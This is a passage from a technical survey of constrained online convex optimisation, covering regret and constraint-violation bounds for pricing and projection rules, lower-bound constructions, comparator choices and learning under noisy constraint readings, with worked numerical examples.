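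Subtracting from the balance makes the rule underestimate past violation. The actual total violation is Q_{T+1} plus the sum of all the r_t, so a large regularizer would hide violation rather than prevent it. Yu and colleagues prove that this sum grows slowly enough to keep the expected violation to order √T log T. The expected regret is of order √T, and neither bound includes a margin. The rate γ_t shrinks like 1/√t and depends only on the current round, so the operator doesn't need to know T. According to Yu and colleagues, Sarkar and Sinha had already removed the need to know T when the constraints are adversarial.

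For the high-probability bound, Yu and colleagues have to control the comparator's total charge on a single run, where it may well be positive. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* describes controlling each individual run as the main obstacle to such bounds. Yu and colleagues use a concentration inequality, which limits how far a sum of random terms can rise above its expected course, and enlarge the regularizer to cancel the excess. With probability at least 1 − δ, the violation is at most of order √T·log(T/δ) + log^(3/2)(T/δ).

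These results assume that each constraint is an independent draw from one distribution and that the losses do not depend on the draws, so they do not cover a market that reacts to the learner's overspending. The balance can also fall far below zero during a long period of savings, which leaves the price close to zero when the learner starts to overspend. The bound on the signed total does not prevent this. For an auditor concerned about long stretches of overspending, the paper has a variant that discards savings, as Sinha and Vaze do. It has √T regret and √T log T hard violation under arbitrary constraints, again without knowing T, but only against round-wise feasible comparators.

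### Paying for less violation with more regret

Regret and violation need not be of the same order. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) lets the designer choose a number β, which makes regret about T^β and hard violation about T^(1−β). Values of β below 1/2 bring no benefit, because no learner can push its worst-case regret below order √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, β = 1/2 gives 1,000 for both. Raising β to 3/4 cuts the violation to about 32 and raises the regret to about 31,600, or 0.03 per round. This is a good trade where a breach does real damage and a slightly worse average loss doesn't.

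The violation bound also grows with the number of action dimensions, which makes it consistent with the lower bound of Sinha and Vaze (2024). They show that regret and violation can both be forced up to order √T, but their construction uses at least as many dimensions as rounds. With few dimensions, a learner may be able to reduce violation without increasing regret. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, prove that in two dimensions a learner can have √T regret and hard violation of order T^(1/3), contrary to what most researchers had believed. Their learner projects onto the constraints revealed so far instead of penalizing violations.

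## Projecting onto the constraints seen so far

A learner that relies on a growing penalty for violations can break the same constraint many times before the penalty is large enough to stop it. *O(√T) Static Regret and Instance Dependent Constraint Violation* (Vaze and Sinha, 2025) instead has the learner store every constraint it has seen and play only actions that satisfy all of them, so it can break only a constraint it has not seen yet. Each violation also removes part of the set of remaining actions. Since that set has a limited size, geometry limits the total violation.

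### The rule and its nested sets

Let S_t be the set of actions in K that satisfy all the constraints g_1, …, g_t. After playing x_t and seeing f_t and g_t, the learner forms S_t, takes a gradient step and projects onto S_t:

x_{t+1} = Π_{S_t}( x_t − η_t ∇f_t(x_t) ), with η_t = D/(G√t).

A round-wise feasible comparator u lies in every S_t, so projecting onto S_t never moves the learner further from u. The regret proof for online gradient descent therefore still applies and gives a regret of at most (3/2)·DG√T for every T.

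For the violation, let p_t be the distance from x_t to S_t. At the nearest point of S_t the value of g_t is at most zero, and moving a distance p_t changes it by at most G·p_t. The hard violation is therefore at most

G·(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T).

The sets are nested, each inside the one before. The learner always plays inside S_{t−1}, so p_t is positive only if the new constraint cuts x_t off. We still need to find how large the sum of the distances p_t can get.

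### One dimension, balls and boxes

In one dimension the sets are intervals. If x_t lies at a distance p_t from S_t, the new constraint has removed a segment of length at least p_t. The removed segments don't overlap and K has length D, so the hard violation is at most GD, regardless of the number of rounds or the choice of constraints.

In the running example, a learner that starts at 0 moves to 1/2 after one round and stays there. Its hard violation is zero and its regret is 0.5. If it starts at 1, it exceeds the limit once, by 0.5. The pricing rule of Sinha and Vaze had a hard violation of 499 over the same thousand rounds. Vaze and Sinha prove that this rule can have a violation of order √T log T even in one dimension with a loss and a constraint that never change. They attribute this to pricing methods treating violation as one more loss to minimise, without using the shape of the permitted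 set.

Some shapes in higher dimensions are just as easy to analyse. Suppose K and all the S_t are balls, with radii r_t. Each new ball lies inside the previous one, so its centre moves by at most r_{t−1} − r_t, and every point of the old ball is within 2(r_{t−1} − r_t) of the new one. These distances add up to at most D, which again gives a bound of GD. For boxes with sides parallel to the axes, the interval argument applies to each side separately and gives a bound of √d·GD in d dimensions.

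For sets of general shape, Vaze and Sinha bound the violation by a quantity that depends on the sets' shapes and the distances between successive sets. An auditor can't calculate this quantity before the run, and Vaze and Sinha had no upper limit on it that held for every sequence. So they added a safeguard that switches the learner to the pricing rule if the violation grows too large, which keeps the worst-case violation at √T log T.

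In nested convex body chasing, a related problem, a player has to stay inside a shrinking set while moving as little as possible. The best methods choose a point near the middle, because later cuts are less likely to reach it. This works poorly for a learner with losses because, as Vaze and Sinha point out, the best action is often at the edge. In the running example, the middle of the permitted interval is 1/4, and choosing it adds 0.25 to the loss each round.

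### Two dimensions: every cut costs area or perimeter

The bound of Balasundaram and colleagues in two dimensions is 4GD·T^(1/3). Their proof measures how much smaller S_t is than S_{t−1} after a breach.

Suppose x_t lies outside S_t, at distance p, and let q be the point of S_t nearest to x_t. Consider the line through q perpendicular to the segment from x_t to q. Since S_t is convex, all of it lies on this line or on the side away from x_t; otherwise it would contain a point closer to x_t than q. Let a and b be the points where the line leaves S_{t−1}, and let w be the distance between them.

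S_{t−1} is convex, so it contains the triangle with corners x_t, a and b. The triangle's interior lies outside S_t. The triangle has base w and height p, so the area of S_t is smaller than that of S_{t−1} by at least pw/2.

**Perimeter.** Let U be the part of S_{t−1} on the far side of the line, which contains S_t. Adding the triangle to U gives a convex shape inside S_{t−1}, with the two sides from x_t to a and b replacing the edge between a and b. A convex shape's perimeter is never longer than that of a convex shape containing it, so the perimeter falls from S_{t−1} to S_t by at least the combined length of these two sides minus w. By Pythagoras, this is at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

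If w is small, the cut removes little area but shortens the perimeter by almost p. If w is large, the perimeter hardly changes but the area falls. We can cover both cases by tracking one measure of size,

L = perimeter + (2/D)·area.

A breach lowers L by at least the larger of √(p² + w²/4) − w/2 and pw/D. As w grows, the first bound falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Both are at least p^(3/2)/√(2D) there, so every breach lowers L by at least that much.

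A flat shape of diameter D has a perimeter of at most πD and an area of at most πD²/4, so L starts at 3πD/2 or less. It can't go below zero. Adding up over the run gives

Σ p_t^(3/2) ≤ (3π/√2)·D^(3/2).

Under this limit, the sum of the distances is largest when all T distances are equal, which makes it about 3.54·D·T^(1/3). Multiplying by G and rounding up gives the theorem.

Because the proof never uses the gradient step, it holds for any learner in the plane that keeps to the constraints it has seen, however it chooses among the remaining actions. Balasundaram and colleagues thought the bound was far too loose for gradient steps, because it treats each round separately, and conjectured that the rule's violation in two dimensions is constant. In three or more dimensions, they found that the obvious substitutes for area and perimeter give bounds worse than √T.

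### Higher dimensions: the length of the learner's path

In *Improved Guarantees for Constrained Online Convex Optimization via Self-Contraction* (May 2026), Sarkar and Sinha used self-contraction, a property of the learner's path, instead of the size of the set. A path is self-contracted if the distance to each point on it never increases before the path reaches that point.

Suppose there are no losses, so the learner only projects. Let x_k be any later action. It lies in S_t because the sets are nested, and projecting onto S_t never increases the distance to a point of S_t. So x_{t+1} is at least as close to x_k as x_t was, which makes the path self-contracted. *Rectifiability of Self-contracted curves in the Euclidean space and applications* (2012) proves that the length of such a path is at most its diameter times a constant that depends only on the dimension. The total projection distance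 therefore stays below a fixed number, however long the run. In *Ubiquitous algorithms in convex optimization generate self-contracted sequences* (2020), Böhm and Daniilidis found that several standard optimisation methods, including alternating projections, also produce self-contracted paths.

A gradient step on the loss can take the learner away from its later actions, but by no more than the length of the step. The total length of the steps is at most D(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T), which is below 2D√T. Sarkar and Sinha's violation bound is also of order √T, without the logarithmic factor in the pricing rule's bound. If the losses are strongly convex, gradient descent can use steps that shrink like 1/t. Their total length is only of order log T, and the bounds on regret and violation become logarithmic too.

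Later papers disagree on whether this √T bound depends on the dimension. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm*, call it independent of the dimension, while Aggarwal states it for a fixed dimension. Both could be right if the exponent 1/2 is the same in every dimension but the constant in front grows. The theorem on path length suggests this, since its own constant must grow with the dimension. For example, let K be the cube [0, s]^d, start the learner at the origin, and let the constraint in round t require coordinate t to equal s. Projection then moves the learner along d edges of the cube, a path of length ds, while the cube's diameter is s√d. The path is therefore √d times as long as the diameter, or 10 times as long in a hundred dimensions. An auditor would need the actual constant before applying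 the √T bound to a learner with high-dimensional actions.

### Shrinking spheres: a lower bound for this rule

Balasundaram and colleagues disproved the conjecture of constant violation in July 2026. In the lower-bound paper, they construct losses and constraints that make the rule's hard violation grow to order T^((d−1)/(2d)) in d dimensions, or T^(1/4) in two dimensions.

In the plane, the construction places √T concentric circles inside a disc, the smallest with half the disc's radius. Neighbouring circles are about D/√T apart, and each has about T^(1/4) marked points. The learner starts at a marked point on the outermost circle, and the rest of the run repeats two moves.

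1. The environment reveals a constraint whose edge is a straight line touching the next smaller circle directly below the learner. This cuts off a small cap with the learner at its top, and the breach is of order GD/√T.
2. For about T^(1/4) rounds, the losses push the learner to the next marked point, where the next constraint is waiting.

A circle curves away from its tangent slowly, so even a shallow cap is fairly wide. The caps have a width of order D·T^(−1/4). The marked points are at least that far apart, so no cap removes a point that the learner has yet to visit. After the last point on a circle, the learner moves to the next circle inward and continues. There are about T^(3/4) marked points, and each causes a breach of order T^(−1/2), so the total breach is of order T^(1/4). The innermost disc satisfies every constraint, so a comparator always exists. Because the learning rule is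 deterministic, the environment can compute the whole sequence in advance.

In higher dimensions, spheres take the place of circles. The table gives the powers of T between which the rule's worst-case violation must lie.

| Dimension of the action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | constant |
| 2 | T^(1/4) | T^(1/3) |
| 3 | T^(1/3) | T^(1/2) |
| 10 | T^(0.45) | T^(1/2) |

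The constants in the lower bound are very small in high dimensions. In ten dimensions, the proof's constant is below 10^(−25), so the bound describes how violation grows in extremely long runs but is too small to matter in practice for shorter ones.

The gap in two dimensions comes from the learner's limited speed. Applied only to the N rounds with a breach, the area and perimeter proof gives a bound of 4GD·N^(1/3). The construction has about T^(3/4) breaches, which makes this bound of order T^(1/4), so the construction uses nearly all the available area and perimeter. A learner that could jump to any remaining action could breach a constraint in every round. Circles about D·T^(−2/3) apart would have room for T marked points, and the violation would reach T^(1/3). But those points would be about D·T^(−1/3) apart, and a gradient step late in the run covers only about D·T^(−1/2). Any proof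 that improves on T^(1/3) therefore has to account for the learner's limited speed.

These lower bounds apply to one learning rule. A different rule with √T regret may have less violation on the same sequence.

### Storing the constraints

A pricing rule stores only its running balance, whereas the projection rule needs every constraint seen so far. The comparison tables in the papers of 2025 and March 2026 list both kinds of rule as requiring one projection onto K per round. This is misleading, because the projection rule projects onto S_t, which is an optimisation problem that can grow with every round. With ten-dimensional actions and linear constraints, each constraint adds eleven numbers. After a million rounds, the learner may have to store 11 million numbers and solve a problem with a million inequalities before each action. Some cases need much less storage and computation. In one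 dimension, for instance, the learner only has to store the two ends of the interval.

The learner can also store less than the full constraint functions. For a breach in round t, it can keep only the half-space

H_t = { x : g_t(x_t) + ∇g_t(x_t)·(x − x_t) ≤ 0 }.

The tangent lies below the function, so H_t contains every action that g_t permits, including the comparator. The distance from x_t to H_t is at least g_t(x_t)/G, so the violation is still at most G times that distance. The regret bound and the two-dimensional violation bound hold unchanged for these half-spaces. The learner needs only the value and slope of the constraint at its own action, and it stores nothing from rounds without a violation.

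A stored constraint never expires, which is a problem if the data can be wrong. If a faulty sensor once reports a speed limit of 0.1 in the running example, the learner stays at or below 0.1 for the rest of the run and loses at least 0.4 per round against the true optimum. The theorem doesn't bound this loss, because it compares the learner only with actions that satisfy every reported constraint.

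Sometimes even projecting onto K takes too much computation. *Projection-free Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar, Chakrabartty and colleagues, 2026) replaces projection with a single linear problem per round, finding the point of K that minimises a weighted sum of the coordinates. This is much easier than projection for many structured sets, but the bounds on both regret and hard violation rise to about T^(3/4).

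### No violation with a fixed constraint: Polyak feasibility steps

All the breaches so far come from constraints the learner hasn't seen yet. If the constraint is the same function g in every round, and the designer knows one action that satisfies it with a margin, the learner can avoid all breaches without storing anything. Hutchinson and Alizadeh proved this in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* (2025). The learner sees only the value and slope of g at its own actions, so it never learns the exact shape of the permitted set.

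Each round has a gradient step followed by a correction:

y_t = x_t − η∇f_t(x_t)

x_{t+1} = the point nearest to y_t in { x : g(x_t) + ∇g(x_t)·(x − x_t) + ρ ≤ 0 }

The correction, a Polyak feasibility step, projects y_t onto a single half-space. This projection has a closed-form solution. If y_t is outside the half-space, it moves against ∇g(x_t) until it reaches the boundary; otherwise it stays where it is. The small margin ρ tightens the constraint.

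The reserve is what makes every round safe. Let z_t be the distance from x_t to the tightened set, where g is at most −ρ. Suppose that outside this set g + ρ is at least σ times the distance to it, for some σ > 0. Projecting x_t onto the half-space would multiply z_t by at most

r = √(1 − σ²/G²).

The gradient step adds at most ηG, so z_{t+1} ≤ r·z_t + ηG. If the learner starts inside the tightened set, z_t never exceeds ηG/(1 − r), and the constraint value is at most −ρ + ηG²/(1 − r). If the designer sets ρ = ηG²/(1 − r), this bound is zero, so the constraint value is zero or less in every round.

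Zhang (2026), in *Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization*, gives the regret bound in a form that shows what the reserve costs. If the permitted set fits in a ball of radius R, regret is at most

2R²/η + ηG²T/2 + GρT/σ.

The last term comes from staying away from the limit. Since ρ is proportional to η, a step size of order 1/√T keeps all the terms at order √T.

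In the running example, σ = G = 1, so r = 0. With T = 1,000 and η = 1/√T, the reserve is 0.032. The learner starts at 0, settles at a speed of 0.468 and never exceeds the limit. Its regret is about 35, compared with 8.2 for a learner that knows the limit in advance and projects onto it. The reserve grows quickly as σ shrinks, and at σ = 0.1 it has to be about 200 times η. If the known safe action has a margin of only 0.1, then η must be 0.0005 or less, which 1/√T reaches only when T is at least four million.

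An auditor who relies on this guarantee has to check the safe starting action and the values of G and σ. If the designer has underestimated G, the reserve may be too small, and the proof no longer rules out a breach. The regret bound is easier to check afterwards. Zhang shows that it still holds with the sum of the squared gradients observed in place of G²T, minus a term for the corrections the learner made. Anyone with a complete log can calculate this version of the bound. On Zhang's test problems it was 38 to 43 per cent below the original, without any change to the learner's actions.

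### No violation with slowly changing constraints

Zero violation is also possible when the constraint changes slowly. If no action's constraint value rises by more than v from one round to the next, an action with a value of −v or less under the latest known constraint is still safe under the next one. The method therefore needs a margin of v in every round, so that such an action always exists. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud et al., 2025) proves zero violation for slowly changing constraints, and Aggarwal notes that the result relies on such a margin and on seeing each constraint exactly after acting.

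Their benchmark is the best permitted action in each round, which is more demanding than a fixed comparator. Let V be the total amount by which the losses and constraints change over the run. For convex losses, the regret bound is of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) or V^(1/7)·T^(6/7), depending on the version of the method. With V = 10 and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the bounds are about 0.02 and 0.19 per round, respectively. If the constraint drifts at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to T, and so do both bounds. The learner then stays safe, but its losses may remain high indefinitely.

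A single jump in a constraint is worse than steady drift. If the speed limit drops from 0.5 to 0.3 between two rounds, a learner running just below 0.5 breaks the new limit before receiving any feedback about it.

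## What no learner can guarantee

When a speed limit drops without warning, no learning rule can prevent the resulting breach. Researchers have also proved limits on what learners can guarantee when they are compared with an action chosen in hindsight, and when they receive only noisy constraint values.

### Constraints that arrive after the action

Suppose an action consists of two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the game lasts two rounds. After the learner acts in round 1, the environment reveals the constraint a ≤ 0 if the learner chose a ≥ 1/2, and the constraint a ≥ 1 otherwise. Either way, the learner has violated the constraint by at least 1/2. In round 2 the environment does the same with b. The learner can now satisfy the first constraint, but that constraint gives no information about the second, so the learner's total hard violation is at least 1. One corner of the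 square of possible actions satisfies both constraints, so a round-wise feasible comparator exists.

Randomising does not help the learner. If the environment picks each constraint by tossing a fair coin, the violation is a or 1 − a with equal probability, so the expected violation is 1/2 whichever a the learner chooses.

Each further coordinate allows one more surprise. To keep the diameter of the action set at D, a cube with d coordinates must have sides of length D/√d. If the constraints have slope G, each surprise adds G times half a side to the violation on average, so d surprises add GD√d/2. With D = G = 1, this total is 0.5 in one dimension and 5 in a hundred dimensions. The one-dimensional total is half the upper bound of GD that the projection rule achieves.

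Balasundaram and colleagues combine an existing lower bound of order √d on both regret and hard violation with the coin-toss argument for regret, using half the coordinates for each. On some sequence, every learner then has regret of at least order √T and hard violation of at least order √d. This lower bound on violation doesn't grow with T when the dimension is fixed, but the upper bounds do in two or more dimensions. The shrinking circles rule out constant violation only for one projection rule, so a different rule might still achieve it in two dimensions.

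But no such learner could bring the violation to zero. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* does prove a zero-violation result, but it assumes that the constraint changes only slightly from one round to the next, so the surprise argument doesn't apply.

### Why hindsight is too strong a comparator

The lower bound above compares the learner with an action that satisfies the constraint in every round. An operator with a monthly budget might prefer the tougher comparison with the best fixed action that stays within the budget over the whole month. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved that no learner can match this comparator in general. Their counterexample is a game with two actions and two kinds of round. We can think of it as a factory that runs or idles while electricity is either cheap or expensive. The learner chooses before it observes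 the price, and its constraint values must average at most zero in the long run.

| Action | Cheap round | Dear round |
|---|---|---|
| Run | reward 1, constraint value −1 | reward 1, constraint value +1 |
| Idle | reward 0, constraint value −1 | reward −1, constraint value −1 |

Let q be the share of dear rounds. If q is at most 1/2, always running satisfies the constraint on average and earns 1 per round. If q is larger, the best fixed strategy runs with probability 1/(2q) and earns 1/2 + 1/(2q) − q per round, which falls to zero when every round is dear.

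The environment repeats two phases.

1. It makes at least one round dear, and continues with dear rounds as long as the learner has run in more than three quarters of all rounds so far.
2. It then makes the same number of rounds cheap.

The first phase always ends if the learner respects the constraint. Otherwise the phase would go on forever while the learner ran in more than three quarters of its rounds, and the learner's average constraint value would approach at least 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. So whenever the first phase ends, the learner has idled in at least a quarter of all rounds so far. The second phase at most doubles the total number of rounds, so by its end the learner has idled in at least an eighth of them and earned at most 7/8 per round on average.

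But exactly half the rounds have now been high-cost, so always running would have satisfied the constraint and earned 1 per round. The learner's regret is therefore at least T/8, and this recurs at the end of every cycle. During a high-cost phase, the learner cannot predict whether enough low-cost rounds will follow to offset its overspending.

Mannor and colleagues also found that, with a single constraint, the most a learner can guarantee is the convex hull of the hindsight reward, which is the largest convex function of q that never exceeds it. In this game the convex hull is 1 − q, so when half the rounds are dear, the learner can guarantee 1/2 per round, although the hindsight reward is 1.

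A spending problem shows the same dilemma with a fixed end date. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes it from 2022 work by Immorlica and others. The learner has a budget of T/2 and can spend 1 or nothing in each of T rounds. The game ends early if the budget runs out. Each unit spent in the first half earns 1/2. Units spent in the second half either all earn 1 or all earn 0, and the learner doesn't know which.

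If the second half is good, the best fixed strategy spends with probability 1/2 in every round and earns 3T/8. If it is bad, the best fixed strategy spends from the start until the budget runs out and earns T/4. A learner that spends S in the first half earns at most T/2 − S/2 in the good case and S/2 in the bad case. It therefore falls short of the best fixed strategy by at least S/2 − T/8 in the good case and T/4 − S/2 in the bad case. These two bounds add up to T/8, so at least one of the shortfalls is T/16 or more, which is about 62 over a thousand rounds.

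### Weaker comparators

The usual remedy is to use a round-wise feasible comparator, meaning one that satisfies the constraint in every round. If the comparator is a randomised strategy, this can mean satisfying the constraint either surely or in expectation in each round. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) distinguishes these two classes of strategies from a third, whose strategies need only satisfy the constraint in expectation over the whole run. Each class contains the one before it.

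The choice of comparator class can change the sign of the regret. In the factory example, suppose half of 1,000 rounds are expensive. The only strategy certain to satisfy the constraint in every round is to idle throughout, which earns −500. Running with probability 1/2 satisfies it in expectation in every round and earns 250. Running throughout satisfies it over the whole run and earns 1,000. A learner that earns 500 therefore has a regret of −1,000, −250 or 500, depending on the class.

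A round-wise feasible comparator may also not exist. If a building must be at least 20 degrees in some rounds and at most 18 in others, no single temperature is permitted in every round, even though each round permits some temperature. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) lets the comparator change its action during the run, so each action has to satisfy only the constraint of the round it is used in. The regret bounds are sublinear if the comparator changes rarely enough. For the building, the bounds are useful if the temperature rule changes with the seasons but not if it changes every hour.

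Liakopoulos and others (2019), as described by Braverman and colleagues, keep a fixed comparator but let it balance overspends against savings within a limited time. The comparator can be any fixed action whose constraint values sum to at most zero over every window of K consecutive rounds. With suitable settings, their method gives regret and total violation of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this bound is about 21,500 for windows of 10 rounds and 100,000 for windows of 1,000. If the window is the whole run, the bound is of order T and guarantees nothing, as expected from the factory game.

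Braverman and colleagues instead limit how unevenly the comparator may spend. Their measure, D, is the amount of spending that would have to move, multiplied by the number of rounds it would move, to bring the comparator within an even allowance per round. Regret is then at most of order √T + √D, up to a logarithmic factor, provided that rewards are at most a fixed multiple of costs. In the spending problem, the strategy that spends everything in the first half has a D of order T², so the bound is of order T and gives no useful guarantee against that strategy. A comparator that shifts its spending by only a few rounds adds little to the bound.

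*A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) keeps the strong comparator but guarantees only a fraction of its reward. If some strategy satisfies every constraint by a margin of at least ρ in every round, the learner earns at least ρ/(1+ρ) of the best hindsight reward, minus a sublinear regret term, and its total violation is also sublinear.

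Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, explain where the fraction comes from. Mix the best hindsight strategy, with weight ρ/(1+ρ), and the strategy with the margin, with weight 1/(1+ρ). If constraint values never exceed 1, the mixture's value in any round is at most

ρ/(1+ρ) · 1 + 1/(1+ρ) · (−ρ) = 0.

The mixture is therefore feasible in every round, and a learner can compete with it. If rewards are never negative, the mixture earns at least ρ/(1+ρ) of the hindsight reward. This fraction is one half for ρ = 1 and one eleventh for ρ = 0.1, so the guarantee is weak when the margin is small. *Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (2026) proves a violation bound of order √T, up to logarithms, for a learner that isn't given the margin. The learner also never exceeds its resource budgets, because it switches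 to an action that consumes nothing just before a budget runs out.

If the constraints change only a little, a learner can guarantee more than a fraction of the best reward. Stradi and colleagues measure the change by a corruption level C, the total distance over all rounds between the actions' mean constraint values and the best-fitting fixed values. If the learner sees every action's constraint values after each round, both its regret and its violation are of order √T + C, up to logarithms. In the factory game where half the rounds are expensive, C equals T, so the bound guarantees nothing.

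With bandit feedback, the violation bound stays the same but the regret bound rises to order √T + C√T. Over a million rounds with C = 1,000, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret. The operator can lower it to about 63,000 by having the learner explore longer at the start, trying all actions evenly for about T^(3/4) rounds, but this raises the violation bound from about 2,000 to 33,000 (again ignoring constants and logarithms).

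Stradi and colleagues average each round's constraint value over the random constraint and the learner's random choice of action, then add up the violations without letting savings in one round offset violations in another. They note that the total violation in the actual rounds can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, even if the learner plays the best strategy throughout. The difference between averaged and actual violations becomes decisive when the measurements are noisy.

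### Two situations with identical readings

So far, the learner has mostly seen exact constraint values, but in practice it may have only a meter with random errors. These errors matter because the learner needs the constraint's value to tell how far away the limit is, since the slope shows only which way to move. In September 2026 Aggarwal proved that with such errors, no learner can guarantee both sublinear hard violation and sublinear regret unless it knows more about the errors.

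The proof uses the running example, where the loss is −x. Compare two situations.

- **Noisy meter.** The speed limit is always 1/2. The meter's reading of the constraint value is too high or too low by 1/4, each with probability 1/2.
- **Moving limit.** The meter is exact. A fair coin sets the speed limit at 1/4 or 3/4 in each round, and the learner acts before it sees the result.

In both situations the reading is x − 1/2, plus or minus 1/4 with equal probability. The slopes are also the same, so the readings give the learner no information about which situation it is in, however long it waits. Its actions therefore have the same probabilities in both. An auditor with only these readings couldn't tell the situations apart either.

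Let y = x − 1/2. With the noisy meter, the regret per round against a speed of 1/2 is −y. With the moving limit, the expected hard violation per round is

V(y) = ½[y − 1/4]_+ + ½[y + 1/4]_+.

Checking the cases y ≤ −1/4, −1/4 ≤ y ≤ 1/4 and y ≥ 1/4 shows that −y + 2V(y) is always the larger of 1/4 and |y|, so it is at least 1/4. Adding up over the run gives

regret with the noisy meter + 2 × hard violation with the moving limit ≥ T/4.

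At least one of the two expected quantities must then be T/12 or more. The table shows some constant speeds over 1,000 rounds.

| Speed | Regret, noisy meter | Expected hard violation, moving limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 80 | 85 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 125 |

For meter errors with standard deviation σ, the general lower bound is min(σ, 1/2)·T/3. No algorithm can do better, because the data don't contain the necessary information.

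The argument depends on the learner not knowing how the errors are distributed. If it knew that the meter was always off by exactly 1/4, it could recognise the noisy meter from a single reading. Aggarwal therefore also considers Gaussian errors with a known standard deviation, where the learner can in principle tell different situations apart, but only slowly.

The simplest pair again has a fixed limit in one situation and a limit that moves up or down by a small amount s in the other. The readings have the same average in both, and differ only slightly in their spread. If s is of order σ/T^(1/4), a run of T rounds is too short to tell them apart reliably, and the cost of this is of order sT, or T^(3/4). More elaborate pairs of random limits agree in their average, their spread and further moments, but still differ in how low the limit can go. They raise the lower bound to order

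min(σ, 1) · T · (log log T / log T)².

Aggarwal's theorem rules out bounds like T^0.99 on both regret and hard violation, though not every sublinear bound. Its constants are small, so for σ = 1 and a million rounds the lower bound is only about 220, compared with 167,000 when the error distribution is unknown. The lower bound exceeds √T only after about 40 million rounds. For shorter runs, the theorem leaves open whether a learner that knows its meter's error distribution can have low hard violation.

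### LEDGER

Noise increases budget violation far less than hard violation. With the moving limit, a learner that always plays 1/2 overspends in half the rounds and underspends by the same amount in the others. Over 1,000 rounds, its expected hard violation is 125, but its largest overspend over any interval averages only about 10.

Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, exploits this cancellation. It keeps a violation balance Q, which starts at zero, and calculates the price of violation as

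w_t = α(e^(αQ_{t−1}) − 1),

where α is a small rate of order √(log T / T). Each round has five steps.

1. Calculate the price w_t from the balance at the end of the previous round.
2. Play x_t and receive noisy readings of the loss slope, the constraint slope and the constraint value.
3. Take a step against the loss slope plus w_t times the constraint slope, then project onto K.
4. If the value reading lies outside the range from −1/α to 1/α, replace it with the nearer end of the range.
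5. Add the result to the balance, subtract a small amount r_t, and reset the balance to zero if it is negative.

The balance uses signed readings because positive parts would accumulate noise. If the true value is zero and the errors are Gaussian, the positive part of the reading averages about 0.4σ, so a balance of positive parts would grow even if the learner never broke the limit. Resetting the balance at zero prevents slack from earlier rounds from hiding later violations. Step 4 prevents a single extreme reading from making the weight on the slope reading very large. The learner sets this weight before the new readings arrive, so that errors in the value reading can't distort the weight on the slope reading from the same round.

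The subtracted term r_t has two parts. A constant part offsets errors from the cut-off and the noise. The other part, which comes from the regularizer of Yu and colleagues, offsets the effect of shrinking steps when the price rises.

The analysis uses the potential Φ(y) = e^(αy) − αy − 1, whose slope is the price. Its slope at zero is zero, so resetting the balance costs almost nothing in the proof. With L = DG and B² = L² + σ², where G now also bounds the root-mean-square length of the noisy slopes, the main inequality implies

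expected regret + expected Φ(Q_T) ≤ 4L√T + 4Lα + 202α²B²T.

Since α² is of order log T / T, the last term grows like log T, and the expected regret is of order √T. Regret can't be lower than −LT, so the expected value of e^(αQ) is at most of order T. The balance is therefore typically at most of order (log T)/α, which is √(T log T). To get from the balance to the true overspend over an interval, the proof adds the subtractions r_t, the parts of readings that step 4 cut off, and the meter errors. The meter errors add at most 4σ√T in expectation, and the other terms are at most of order √(T log T).

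The constants are large. For the running example with σ = 1/4 and a million rounds, the theorem bounds expected regret by about 4,400 and expected budget violation by about 110,000, where the largest possible violation is 500,000. With the theorem's settings, the violation bound guarantees nothing for runs shorter than about 40,000 rounds. At 1,000 rounds with the noisy meter, the price can't reach 1, the level at which the learner would slow down. A learner that starts at 0 reaches full speed in three steps and stays there, overspending by about 499.

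LEDGER needs T, σ and the bound G in advance. An operator who doesn't know T can use the doubling trick, and both bounds keep the same order.

### Why the logarithm is necessary

LEDGER's violation bound is larger than √T by a factor of √(log T). Aggarwal shows that no learner with √T regret can remove this factor when the noise is Gaussian with a fixed σ. The loss is again −x, and the constraint never changes, but it has two possible forms:

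- a loose constraint, ρ(x − 1) ≤ 0, which permits every speed up to 1, so the best action is 1;
- a strict constraint, ρx ≤ 0, which permits only a speed of 0.

Both constraints have slope ρ, so subtracting ρx from the learner's reading leaves noise around −ρ under the loose constraint and around 0 under the strict one. When ρ is small, the learner needs many rounds to tell the two constraints apart.

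Let Z be the average of 1 − x_t over the run. Under the loose constraint, the expected value of Z is R/T, where R is the expected regret. Under the strict constraint every positive speed overspends, so the expected value of Z is 1 − V/(ρT), where V is the expected budget violation. The similarity of the readings limits how much these two expectations can differ. A standard comparison of the two probability distributions gives

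1 − V/(ρT) ≤ e^(Tρ²/(2σ²)) · √(R/T).

Now suppose that a learner guarantees an expected budget violation of at most W, with W no larger than T/2. Choosing ρ = 2W/T makes the left side at least 1/2, and squaring gives

R ≥ (T/4) · e^(−4W²/(σ²T)).

With σ = 1 and a million rounds, a guarantee of W = 500 forces worst-case regret of at least 92,000, and W = 1,000 forces at least 4,600. Regret as low as 1,000 requires W to be at least 1,175. If W is a fixed multiple of √T, the exponent is constant and worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. Reducing regret to order √T requires W to grow like √(T log T).

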